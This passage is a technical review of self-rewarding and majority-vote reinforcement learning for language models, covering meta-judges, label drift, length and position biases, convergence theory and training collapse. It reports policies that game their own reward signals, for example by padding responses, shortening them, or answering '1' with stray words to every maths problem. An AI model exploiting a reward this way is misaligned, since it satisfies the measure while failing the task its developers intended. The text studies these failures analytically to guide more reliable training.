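After M1, Yuan and colleagues gave the model no further examples of grading, so its judging could improve only as a side effect of learning to write better responses. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, expected that progress would stall under this arrangement or that the policy would overfit the judge. They added a third role, the meta-judge, in which the same model compares two of its own judgements and picks the more accurate one.

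The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first trained it on the grading examples from the earlier experiment. In each round, the model wrote seven responses to every prompt and graded each response 11 times. For each prompt, the researchers selected the response whose grades varied most, since the judge was least certain about it. The meta-judge compared each pair of judgements of that response in both orders. A rating system like the one used in chess turned the results into a ranking, and the best and worst judgements formed a preference pair. The researchers then trained the model with DPO on pairs of judgements and pairs of responses together.

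Wu and colleagues also changed how they selected pairs of responses, because always choosing the highest score made responses longer every round. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the chosen response is the shortest one that scores at least

$$(1-\rho)\,S_{max} + \rho\,S_{min}$$

With scores between 3 and 5 and ρ = 0.4, responses scoring 4.2 or higher count as equally good, and the shortest of them becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is the longest one in a band of the same width at the bottom of the range.

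After four rounds, the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4% on a version of AlpacaEval that corrects statistically for length. Ordinary self-rewarding with the same control on length reached 35.5%. Responses stayed at about 2,000 characters, but the researchers had to strengthen the control during training, raising ρ from 0 with a simple cap on length in the first round to 0.32 in the next two and 0.4 in the last. With ρ at 0 in the fourth round, responses averaged 2,212 characters. The control kept the judge's preference for length out of the training pairs, but the judge still had that preference.

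The judge's agreement with human rankings showed almost no net change over four rounds of training. It was 63.2% before the loop began, fell to 57.7% after the first round, rose to 66.6% after the second, and then slipped to 63.4% and 63.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that the model's own responses had moved away from the human-written ones in the test. Over the same four rounds, agreement with GPT-4 on responses from the starting model rose from 51.5% to 57.4%, so an evaluation by GPT-4 alone would have found a better judge. The GPT-4 comparison covers only 170 pairs, which gives a sampling error of about four points, so the difference between the two measures is suggestive at most.

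The evidence of label drift is clearer. Wu and colleagues had successive judges grade responses from the same original model, and the average grade rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 after two rounds of training the judge. The meta-judge is the likely cause. When two judgements gave different scores, it preferred the one that gave the higher score 63% of the time at first and 97.7% of the time after one round of training. When the scores were equal, it picked the judgement shown first 47.8% of the time before that round and 87.8% after.

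The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and they report that the meta-judge's position bias hindered further improvement in the third. The meta-judge was meant to correct the judge, but its own biases went uncorrected and passed into the grades within a round.

### Three mechanisms of label drift

**Length preference accumulates over rounds.** Suppose the judge adds a small bonus b for each extra character, and response lengths follow a normal distribution with variance s². By the formula for the optimal policy, one round reweights responses of length L by e^(bL/β), which shifts the average length by s²b/β. If each round uses the latest model as its reference, T rounds shift the average by Ts²b/β.

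In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, average response length grew by 460 characters in the first round of self-training and by 1,000 in the second. The faster growth does not prove that the judge's preference for length had strengthened, because the second round used 75% more pairs and a constant preference is enough to keep responses growing.

**With a co-trained judge, self-preference can grow each round.** Judges tend to favour responses that resemble their own, plausibly because they score text higher when they assign it a higher probability. If a familiar phrase wins a comparison, DPO makes it more probable, and the judge may then favour it more in the next round. Neither Yuan et al. nor Wu et al. measured this effect separately. Some other methods use the model's own probabilities as the reward, which makes the preference for probable text the entire training signal.

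**Score differences shrink until pairs are noise.** Suppose the true quality of the responses to a prompt has a spread (standard deviation) of s, the judge's errors have a spread of e, and both are normal and independent. The probability that the judge ranks a random pair correctly is then

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin\left(s/\sqrt{s^2+e^2}\right)}{180^\circ}$$

When s equals e, the judge is right 75% of the time. When training has made the responses so alike that s is a quarter of e, it is right 58% of the time. Picking the best and worst of several responses helps, but accuracy still falls in the same way as the responses become more alike. Standard DPO makes this worse because it uses only which response won, so it treats a pair with scores of 4.8 and 4.7 the same as a pair with scores of 5 and 1.

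Scores can also bunch together because the judge distinguishes poorly between responses. When Yuan and colleagues left out the human-ranked grading examples, the model's scores converged on 4. Many outputs also did not follow the required format, and the two rounds yielded only 541 and 429 usable pairs. Wu and colleagues found frequent ties on the five-point scale and had to average many judgements to separate responses. Averaging reduces random variation between judgements but not any error they all share.

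### Two internal rewards that contradict each other

A researcher can use a model trained with DPO to score a response in two ways. One is to prompt the model to grade the response. The other is to compute the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which measures how much training has raised the response's probability. The DPO loss described earlier trains the model to give the chosen response a higher implicit reward than the rejected one.

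In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared the two scores while repeating the self-rewarding procedure on Mistral-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters. The scores picked different winners on 49.5% of newly generated pairs in the first iteration, 50.3% in the second and 52.5% in the third, compared with the 50% expected if both picked at random.

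If the two scores disagree on half the pairs, how inaccurate they must be depends on whether their errors are related. If the scores are right with probabilities a and b, and their errors are independent, they disagree with probability a + b − 2ab. This equals one half only when a or b is one half, so at least one score would be no better than chance. If the errors tend to fall on different pairs, both scores could be somewhat better than chance, but their average accuracy could not exceed 75%.

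The pairs from the previous round are more revealing because the model had just trained on those labels, so its implicit reward should reproduce them closely. Yet the prompted judge disagreed with the implicit reward on 48% to 50% of these pairs. Zhou and colleagues point out that this mostly reflects disagreement between the current judge and the previous one. They suggest that the newer judge may be better, which would mean the earlier labels were poor, or that its judging may not have improved as intended. The disagreement rate does not show which explanation is correct.

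To address this, Zhou and colleagues add a penalty when the two scores disagree and apply DPO only to pairs on which the scores agree. The prompted judge uses two templates, each with the responses in both orders, to reduce the influence of wording and position. They report a 14% improvement in the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 is again the evaluator.

### Using earlier rounds as a check

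Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, looked for unreliable labels by comparing each model with its predecessor. Their models, which had about 7 billion parameters, graded responses poorly when prompted, so their version of self-rewarding ranks responses by the implicit reward instead.

1. The current model writes five responses to a prompt and ranks them.
2. The previous round's model ranks the same five responses.
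3. For each prompt, the researchers compute Kendall's τ, which is 1 when the rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. They convert it to a consistency rate, (τ + 1)/2, and average this over all prompts to get C.
4. DPO trains with weight C on the current model's preferences and weight 1 − C on the same preferences reversed.

The fourth step works like the softened labels in Constitutional AI. With C = 0.73, the best fit raises the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one until β times the change in log-odds is ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1. With C = 0.92, that product is about 2.4. Labels that flip between rounds therefore have less effect.

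Wang and colleagues measured accuracy on five sets of questions with reference answers, so their results are better evidence of whether answers are correct than a win rate is. The table shows averages. The external reward comes from a separate reward model, which the researchers improved further with the correct answers.

| | Before self-training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
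| Llama-2, plain self-rewarding | 49.4% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| Llama-2, CREAM | 49.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| Llama-2, external reward | 49.4% | 58.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3, plain self-rewarding | 80.2% | 81.0% | 80.7% |
| Llama-3, CREAM | 80.2% | 81.7% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3, external reward | 80.2% | 83.1% | 82.1% |

On the weaker Llama-2, plain self-rewarding lowered accuracy by nine points in two rounds. Self-generated labels clearly hurt performance on the true objective here, although the reward was the implicit one and not the prompted judge that Yuan and colleagues used. CREAM prevented the loss but raised accuracy by only about one point, compared with ten for the external reward. On Llama-3, CREAM gained about three points and did better than the external reward.

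The rankings were unstable without CREAM. On Llama-3, rankings from the first two models that Wang and colleagues compared had the same best and worst of five responses for 3% of prompts. Random rankings would match this way for 5%. The figure for the next two models was 12%. With CREAM, it rose to 19% for the first pair and 59% for the second.

A judge can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. One that always prefers the longer response ranks responses identically in every round, so CREAM would give its labels full weight. When Wang and colleagues checked consistency against the external reward model instead of the previous round's model, Llama-2 did better on four of the five question sets after one round, while Llama-3's results were mixed. Comparing a model with its earlier version is most useful when the model is already fairly reliable.

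*ConsistRM* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a judge without human labels. The judge votes eight times on each pair of responses, with +1 for one response and −1 for the other. The average of these votes is added to the average of the pair's pseudo-labels from earlier rounds, and the sign of the sum becomes the new pseudo-label. If the current votes average −0.2 and the past labels average 0.5, the sum is 0.3 and the label stays positive. A vote that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and a vote against it earns −1. If the sum is zero, the pair contributes nothing. Matching votes earn a small extra reward if their written critiques are among those that most resemble the others.

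The judge started from Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks for judges rose from 70.9% to 73.5%. Reinforcement learning on labelled data reached 72.5%, and majority voting without the memory reached 71.7%. Combining the memory with current votes, but leaving out the reward for similar critiques, reached 72.2%, so the memory accounts for about half a point of the gain over majority voting.

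The memory slows label drift, but it also makes early mistakes harder to correct. If every past label for a pair was +1 and all eight current votes are −1, the two averages cancel and the judge learns nothing from the pair in that round. Liang and colleagues trained only a judge, on a fixed collection of responses. Their results show that self-generated labels can improve a judge when no policy is learning to exploit it, which is an easier setting than self-rewarding.

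### Correcting one bias can strengthen another

Length control removes a known error from the training pairs, but the policy still gains from any other error the judge makes. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO against a separate, frozen reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the response. They compared no penalty with two penalty strengths, using four random seeds for each setting.

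The penalty shortened responses as intended. It also made the policy express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same under the penalty, so a team that checked only MMLU and response length would have concluded that the penalty had worked.

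Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful substitution, even if the true reward of every response in the set is known. This is because two reward functions can behave identically on that set but differ on the responses the newly trained policy writes. Evaluation therefore needs samples from the trained policy and measurements of both the true reward and several biases. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed reported enough to rule out substitution.

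The experiment used a frozen judge, so it shows a new form of exploitation, not label drift. When the judge is trained along with the model, the correction may also change the judge. Wu and colleagues kept length steady, but the meta-judge's preference for high scores grew rapidly. This does not show that controlling length caused the growth, but it does show that steady length is weak evidence that the judge is reliable.

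### What the convergence theorem guarantees

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theoretical explanation of why these loops succeed. Its reward in round t is the model's own log-probability, r_t(y|x) = log π_t(y|x). In each round, the trainer samples n pairs from the current model and runs a DPO-style update with that model as the reference.

The theorem concerns the model's most likely response to a prompt, y*(x). A quantity called the policy condition number, κ₀, is the average over prompts of 1 divided by the starting model's probability for that response. If the model gives its top response a probability of 0.1 on every prompt, κ₀ is 10. After T rounds, with high probability and up to constants and logarithmic factors,

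$$F_T \lesssim \frac{1}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}\left(c^{-1/2} + \kappa_0^{1/2}\,(1+\sqrt{nc})^{-(T-1)/2}\right)$$

The left side, F_T, is the share of prompts on which the final model gives its own top response a probability of 1 − δ or less. The bound on this share falls as n grows, and the term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that repeated rounds overcome the effect of a poor starting model.

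The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The set of models that training can reach includes the exact solution of each round's optimisation problem.
- The strength of the KL penalty, β, is at most about 1/√n.
- The model's probability for its top response never falls below some c > 0, for any prompt in any round, including the start.
- The top response always beats the runner-up by a log-probability margin of at least γ > 0.

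The assumption about c weakens the conclusion considerably. Because c covers the starting model, κ₀ can never exceed 1/c. The second term in the brackets is therefore no larger than the first even after one round, so further rounds can at most halve the bound. With c = 0.01, κ₀ = 100 and n = 10,000, the bracketed expression equals 20 after one round, about 10.9 after three and about 10.1 after five. The bound still depends on the starting model's weakness through c.

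For long responses, c is also extremely small. If a model gives its most likely token a probability of 0.9 at each of 200 steps, the whole response has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If we ignore constants and set γ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the bound falls below 1 only when n exceeds about six billion samples per round.

The more basic limitation is that correctness appears nowhere in the theorem. Fu and colleagues themselves write that early rounds "are not aimed at fitting an external true preference". With this reward, the exact update, using the KL penalty as defined earlier, is

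$$\pi_{t+1}(y|x) \propto \pi_t(y|x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

Suppose a model is asked for a date and gives a wrong year a probability of 0.5, the right year 0.3 and another wrong year 0.2. With β = 1, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them. After two rounds, the first wrong year has a probability of about 0.87, and the right year has fallen from 0.3 to about 0.11. The model has improved by the theorem's measure, because it is more certain of its top response, but it now answers correctly less often.

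The same update would have helped if the right year had started at 0.5. The update sharpens the distribution by raising probabilities to a power. This preserves their order, so the exact update never changes which response is most likely, however many rounds it runs.

Unlike a log-probability reward, the prompted judge that Yuan and colleagues used can rank a less probable response above a more probable one. Such reversals could let the model's judgement add information that its most likely answer lacks, but they could also let a biased judge replace a good answer with a bad one. A theorem about log-probability rewards covers neither case.

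## Majority-vote and confidence rewards: early gains, later collapse

Majority-vote and confidence rewards come from the policy's own samples and probabilities, so they contain no information beyond what the policy already tends to answer. Many researchers tried them in 2025, mostly on mathematics, where a program can easily check whether two final answers match. Early results came close to those from training on correct answers, but longer runs often collapsed.

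### How the trainer computes the reward

A majority-vote reward gives 1 to responses that end in the most common final answer and 0 to the rest. An early example is TTRL (test-time reinforcement learning), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025.

Voting works well when a model's mistakes are scattered. If a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and six different wrong answers 10% of the time each, the right answer will almost always win a vote over 32 samples. If the model instead gives a single wrong answer 45% of the time, the vote will be wrong more often than right.

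Confidence rewards use the policy's probabilities in place of a vote. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, compare four of them with majority voting:

- Probability: the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in the response.
- Trajectory-level entropy: the average log-probability of the tokens in the response.
- Token-level entropy: the average entropy of the policy's next-token distribution, with a minus sign. Entropy is low when a few tokens hold most of the probability.
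- Self-certainty: the average KL divergence between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the policy's next-token distribution. It is large when the policy strongly prefers some tokens to others.

All four increase as the policy becomes more certain, whether or not its answer is correct.

### What sharpening does to a single prompt

He and colleagues work out what one round of training on the majority vote would do if it solved the KL-penalised problem exactly. If the majority answer has probability p before the round, its probability afterwards is

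$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

The majority answer's odds grow by e^(1/β), the same factor as for any answer that a judge accepts, and all other answers shrink in proportion. With β = 1, an answer that starts at 0.60 takes over quickly:

| Exact updates | Majority answer | Rival answer that starts at 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.06 |
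| 3 | 0.97 | 0.02 |

Accuracy on this prompt rises from 60% to 97% if the majority answer is right, but falls from 30% to 2% if the rival answer is right.

He and colleagues prove that if the same answer wins the vote in every round and each update makes that answer more likely, its probability approaches 1 geometrically, with a rate of e^(−1/β). The policy ends up as the reference model restricted to responses with that answer, so its reasoning can still vary. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) similarly concludes that a majority-vote reward drives the most likely answer's probability to 1, and attributes collapse to prompts where that answer is wrong.

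The stated rate fits exact updates better than real training, which takes one gradient step per vote and moves only part of the way to the exact update. A probability that rises at every step does not necessarily converge to 1. For example, if it goes from 0.6 to 0.65 to 0.675, with each step half the size of the last, it never passes 0.7.

The formula also treats the latest policy as the reference in each round. If the reference remained the starting model, the exact solution with β = 1 would stay at 0.80 however long training went on. But researchers often use a much weaker penalty. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.001. At that value the exact solution multiplies the odds by e^1000, so even a fixed reference would hardly restrain the policy.

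Complete sharpening would usually be a good outcome. For example, a policy might be trained on ten prompts. On six of them, the majority answer is right and has a probability of 0.6. On the other four, the majority answer is wrong and the right answer has a probability of 0.2. The policy's average accuracy starts at 44%. After complete sharpening, it is always right on the six prompts and always wrong on the four, so its accuracy is 60%. A single response is now as accurate as a majority vote was before training. This explains an early gain followed by a plateau, but not a fall to near zero.

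### Parity with correct answers, then collapse

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised for mathematics. At each step, the model wrote 32 responses to each of 16 problems, and the trainer rewarded responses whose answer matched the majority answer for that problem. A comparison run rewarded matches with the correct answer instead. The researchers tested the models from both runs on problems from the AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC contests, which neither run had used for training.

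| Training set | Problems | Result of majority-vote training |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12,000 | Matched training on correct answers, but collapsed when training ran beyond two passes |
| AIME, 1983–2023 | 919 | Matched training on correct answers over ten passes |
| DAPO, a harder set | 17,398 | Peaked at 400–600 steps with about 75% of the final accuracy from correct answers, then collapsed |

Peak accuracy was roughly double the starting model's on all three training sets. The parity on AIME is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because ten passes through 919 problems take only about 570 steps, and the DAPO run was still near its peak at that point.

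The DAPO run peaked after between 6,400 and 9,600 problems, roughly halfway through its first pass, so repeated exposure to the same problems cannot explain the decline.

When accuracy collapsed, the majority-vote reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. One problem, for example, asks how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the answer is 8). Before training, the model began to work through the possible squares. After 1,200 steps, its entire response was the word "espionage" followed by a final answer of 1. It also answered 1 to unrelated problems, each time with different stray words around it.

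This behaviour maximises the reward. If every response to every prompt ends in 1, 1 wins every vote and every response earns the full reward. The text before the answer has no effect on the reward, so nothing keeps it coherent.

Collapse is also hard to reverse. Once all 32 responses agree, the group baseline reduces each response's credit to zero. Only the KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the starting model, and at a strength of 0.001 it does so very weakly.

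### How one answer can take over every prompt

The sharpening theorem does not describe this kind of collapse. It assumes that the same answer wins every vote on a prompt, so the policy becomes certain of the answer it first preferred. A prompt whose first majority answer was 8 should therefore converge to 8, but the collapsed model ignores the prompt, and its majority answer changed to 1.

The theorem treats each prompt separately, but all prompts share the same network. A simple model shows why that matters. Suppose the policy ignores the prompt with probability q and answers 1. Otherwise it answers as before, giving the prompt's own top answer a share m of its responses. With enough samples, the shortcut wins the vote when q is greater than m(1 − q), which means

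$$q > \frac{m}{1+m}$$

To win the vote, the shortcut must have a probability above 0.44 on an easy prompt with m = 0.8, but only above 0.23 on a hard prompt with m = 0.3. The vote penalises the shortcut below this threshold and rewards it above. Because the weights are shared, rewarding the shortcut on one prompt also makes the policy more likely to use it on others. The shortcut could therefore win first on hard prompts and then spread to easier ones.

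None of these experiments tested this model directly, but it fits the sudden jump in reward and the earlier collapse on the harder dataset. Shafayat and colleagues similarly suggest that, on difficult problems, it is easier for the policy to optimise for consistency than to learn the task.

### Five rewards and three ways to fail

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a much smaller model, on the DAPO problems. As in the earlier experiment, training with majority-vote rewards at first matched or beat training on correct answers, but then accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. They also tested the four confidence rewards, tuning the settings for each separately. They describe three patterns of failure.

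Majority voting and self-certainty degraded most gradually and did not collapse within one pass through the data. He and colleagues suggest that majority voting lasts longer because it acts on final answers, which avoids rewarding quirks in individual tokens.

The probability reward made responses too short. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 20-token response has a probability of about 0.12 and a 100-token response has a probability of about 0.00003. The shorter response gets more than 4,000 times the reward, although the policy assigns every token the same probability.

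**Repetition collapse.** Both entropy rewards average over the response, so the policy can raise them by adding predictable text. If a response has 100 tokens with probability 0.9 each, its average log-probability is about −0.105. Adding 100 repetitive tokens with probability 0.999 each raises the average to about −0.053, even though they contribute nothing.

Averaging over tokens removes the incentive to be brief but creates an incentive to pad. This is another case where correcting one bias in a reward introduces a different one.

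The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the strength of the KL penalty and the number of responses per prompt. Training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the choices that had made training most stable, the policy still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four passes through the data.

That figure is not directly comparable to the 400 to 600 steps at which the 7-billion-parameter model peaked. The most stable setting lasted far longer when measured by the number of problems seen. Its four passes covered roughly 70,000 problems, counting repeats, while the larger model had seen fewer than 10,000 at its peak.

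In He and colleagues' experiments, tuning one model delayed its collapse but did not prevent it. They conclude that the timing of collapse depends on what the model already knows and not on engineering choices. This is too strong, because they also report that the mini-batch size and the number of responses made a significant difference.

The two groups' results also show that collapsed policies can differ greatly in entropy. In the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, the policy's entropy fell faster than it did under training on correct answers. Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model produced almost random words before its answer, so its token entropy was very high even though the final answer hardly varied.

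### What happened on individual problems

He and colleagues tested whether a confidence reward corrects mistakes or only reinforces them by training a separate copy of the model on each of 25 mathematics problems. Each copy trained for 100 epochs, with trajectory-level entropy as the reward and eight responses per update. They then checked each copy's answer under greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token.

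Training changed whether the greedy answer was correct on only three of the 25 problems. Two went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong. On the other 22, the model became more certain of an answer that was already right or wrong.

Performance on a problem seemed to improve or worsen depending on whether the highest-reward response was usually correct. That response was correct for most of training on the two problems that improved, but switched between correct and wrong on the one that got worse.

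These three changes are compatible with sharpening. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token at each step, so its answer can differ from the one in the response with the highest average log-probability. When training makes that response more likely, greedy decoding can start to produce it. The correct answer was already among the model's likely responses, so the reward did not have to add new knowledge.

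The effect of sharpening varied from problem to problem in the single-problem runs, so an average gain can hide problems on which the policy has become confidently wrong. He and colleagues tested some of these models on problems outside their training and found that training on a wrong label can still improve performance on other problems. The runs cannot show one answer taking over every prompt, because each run contained only one prompt.

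### Small datasets, easy problems and fixed labels

Majority-vote training is more stable on small datasets. Shafayat and colleagues tried test-time training, in which a model adapts to the questions it is about to answer. They trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 without the correct answers, then tested on the same problems. The gain over a majority vote from the starting model was modest, but accuracy did not collapse.

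The policy did converge on nearly identical responses to each problem, so the reward was close to its maximum. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that, with only 30 problems, the policy can learn a separate answer for each one. All the responses to a problem then agree, so the credits are zero and training effectively stops. With a large dataset, the policy keeps encountering problems on which its responses disagree, so training continues to reward any strategy that makes them agree.

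He and colleagues give a compatible explanation, that small datasets change the policy locally while large ones shift its overall behaviour. They report that small datasets prevented collapse even when the model's initial preferences were all wrong. A policy can therefore avoid collapse without learning correct answers, because it can settle permanently on a wrong answer to each training problem and still be able to solve other problems.

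Removing hard problems also helped. Shafayat and colleagues trained on only the easiest third of the DAPO problems for three passes, about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Accuracy did not collapse, and it reached levels comparable to those from training on the full set with correct answers. The selection worked whether they ranked problems by the starting model's accuracy or by how often its responses agreed, and ranking by agreement needs no correct answers.

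On the easy problems, the majority-vote reward quickly settled at around 0.9, so switching to the same answer for every problem could raise it by at most 0.1, compared with 0.6 if only 40% of responses agreed. The small possible gain may be why the policy did not collapse, but the easy set was also smaller, and the experiment does not separate the two effects. Shafayat and colleagues add that collapse could still occur with more training.

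The researchers repeated the main experiments with Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model without specialised training in mathematics. It was stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the older AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO. It did not collapse on the easy problems within the same amount of training, even though they had been selected using the other model.

Keeping the labels fixed addresses the problem more directly. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the starting model, stored the winning answers and trained against them without updating them. Training was much more stable than with the original method and reached comparable accuracy. The policy can no longer get full reward by answering 1 to every problem, because 1 is rewarded only where it is the stored label.

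This experiment is good evidence that label drift, and not just poor labels, contributed to the collapse. The stored labels came from the same model and contained its mistakes, but the policy could not change them. Fixed labels cannot improve as the policy does, but in this experiment, continually updating the labels brought little benefit and caused instability.

The researchers could also avoid the collapse by stopping training early. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on all the held-out test sets, and a validation set of about 174 problems with correct answers (1% of DAPO) was enough to find that step. Early stopping keeps the early gains with few trusted labels, but it does not make longer training useful.

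### Why the starting model matters

Most of the successes involve models that were already strong at mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen et al., 2026) compared several model families using 1,024 training problems. With majority-vote rewards, only the mathematics-specialised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B improved, on both mathematics and science. Qwen2.5-3B improved temporarily on science, then collapsed after 500 steps as its responses converged on a single output. Rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested.

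The result for self-certainty looks worse than in the experiments by He and colleagues, where it was among the slowest rewards to degrade. Both findings can hold, because He and colleagues tuned the settings for each reward and observed only that self-certainty degraded slowly within one pass. The difference still shows that one successful run is weak evidence about another model or training set-up.

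Comparing model families does not show why one succeeds. Rahman and colleagues therefore varied how they prepared a single model, Llama-3.2-3B, before majority-vote training. They pretrained some versions further on about 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then fine-tuned the models on 43,500 problems, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions.

| Preparation of Llama-3.2-3B | Result of majority-vote training |
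|---|---|
| Standard instruction-tuned version | No improvement, or a decline |
| Final solutions only, with or without extra pretraining | No substantial improvement |
| Reasoning traces | Modest improvement |
| Extra pretraining and reasoning traces | Largest improvement |

The same reward could help or fail depending on the starting model. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to faithful reasoning, meaning that a response's steps support its final answer. This fits the results, but a language model judged faithfulness, and the researchers checked its judgements against people's only on a small scale. Fine-tuning on reasoning traces could also have improved the model in other ways.

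He and colleagues use the link between collapse and the starting model to define a measure called the Model Collapse Step. It is based on how far a model can train on its own intrinsic reward before it collapses. A model whose confidence tracks correctness should last longer. They report that the measure accurately predicts how much a model gains from reinforcement learning, without requiring a full training run. The collapsed policy can be discarded, since the run serves only to test the starting model.

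### Changing how agreement earns a reward

Several methods still reward agreement but make it harder for an answer to win the vote by chance. Co-Reward, described by He and colleagues, asks each question in two wordings and takes a majority vote on each. An answer earns one point for matching the vote on the original question and another for matching the vote on the rephrased one.

Suppose most responses to the original wording of 17 × 24 give 398, while most responses to a rephrased version give 408, the correct answer. Each answer then earns one point, so the reward no longer favours the mistake. Rephrasing can expose errors like this one, which depend on wording. If most responses to both wordings give 398, that answer earns two points and the second vote has not helped. A policy that answers 1 to every question also earns both points.

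Another method, EMPO, groups responses by meaning and rewards each response by its group's share of the total. If ten responses split into groups of six, three and one, the responses in them earn 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 respectively. Majority voting would give 1 to responses in the largest group and 0 to the others. EMPO gives minority answers some credit, but its reward is also highest when all responses agree.

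RLCCF combines the votes of several models and gives more weight to models whose own answers are consistent. This helps if the models make different mistakes, but if one model is consistently wrong, the weighting gives its error more influence.

*RESTRAIN* (Yu, Su and colleagues, 2026) relies less on the majority answer. It uses the policy's whole distribution of answers and penalises both overconfident responses and prompts whose responses show little agreement. Penalising low-agreement prompts is a sensible precaution, because a shared shortcut could win the vote most easily there. But a policy can also be confident because it is right, and without known correct answers the trainer cannot directly distinguish that confidence from the kind that precedes collapse.

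## Why wrong majority labels often do little harm

Majority-vote training corrects some wrong majorities, which it could not do if it only sharpened the answers to each prompt, because the answer that won the first vote would keep winning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites the original TTRL results, in which training on votes raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority answers on MATH-500, a 500-problem test, from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even single responses were right more often than the majority had been before. Across the published comparisons the paper collects, training on votes produced between 55% and 111% of the gain from training on correct answers. The figures for TTRL are biased upward, because it trained on the test questions and its comparison model did not.

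In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on majority votes among its own responses, with 256 problems per step and 16 responses per problem. They tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of these. After 20 steps of training, the majority answer was right on 13 of the 66, or about 20%. Resampling an unchanged model corrects only about 7% of wrong majorities, so the additional corrections must have come largely from updates on other problems.

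He and colleagues saw the same effect in their single-problem runs, where training on a wrong label could still correct mistakes on other problems.

### One update sums over many prompts

A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would increase some quantity fastest. For a response, the relevant quantity is its log-probability. A training step on votes combines these gradients as follows:

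1. The policy writes a group of responses to each prompt, and the vote gives each response a positive or negative credit.
2. The trainer multiplies each response's gradient by its credit and adds up the results, which gives one gradient per prompt.
3. It adds the gradients of all the prompts in the batch and moves the shared weights once, in the direction of the total.

A wrong label affects only its own prompt's term in this total. Wilson and colleagues found that, on a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a small step along a prompt's own gradient changed the model's output on that prompt less than twice as much as a step along another prompt's gradient did. With at least 64 prompts in the batch, a prompt's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in its output on all three models they tested.

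The other prompts can therefore outweigh a wrong label. In the first training batch of the 4-billion-parameter model, 76 prompts had a wrong majority but at least one correct response. The researchers estimated that the update based on majority labels would still raise the probability of a correct answer on 82% of these prompts.

A wrong label can also grade many responses correctly. Suppose 6 of 16 responses give the wrong answer that wins the vote, 2 give the right answer, and 8 give various other wrong answers. The label wrongly rewards the 6 and wrongly denies reward to the 2, but it correctly gives no reward to the other 8.

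### Shrinkage, misdirection and error coherence

Let G_true be the update that correct answers would have produced from a batch, and G_vote the update that the votes produced from the same responses. Wilson and colleagues split the voted update into two parts:

$$G_{vote} = (1-\lambda)\,G_{true} + E_\perp$$

The number λ is the shrinkage, the share of the true update that is missing when the labels come from voting. Shrinkage alone acts much like a lower learning rate. The remainder, E_⊥, is perpendicular to the true update and changes what the model learns. Its length divided by the length of G_true is the misdirection, R.

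Less misdirection remains when the errors are scattered, like a slip in one multiplication, than when they are shared, like a habit of forgetting to discard impossible solutions to equations. Error coherence, ρ_e, is the average alignment between the errors of two prompts. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical.

When B vectors have typical length s and average alignment ρ, the squared length of their sum is Bs²(1 + (B−1)ρ). Unrelated vectors partly cancel, so the length of their sum grows only with the square root of B. Once B is well above 1/ρ, a shared direction dominates and the length grows in proportion to B.

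Proposition 2 in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* applies this formula to both the errors and the true signal. If a fraction ε of the prompts have wrong labels, then

$$R^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\,\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\,\rho_g}$$

Here s_e and s_g are the typical lengths of the errors and of the true-label gradients, and ρ_g is the coherence of the true signal. If ρ_e is exactly zero, misdirection falls to zero as the batch grows, whatever the error rate. Otherwise it levels off at ε(s_e/s_g)√(ρ_e/ρ_g).

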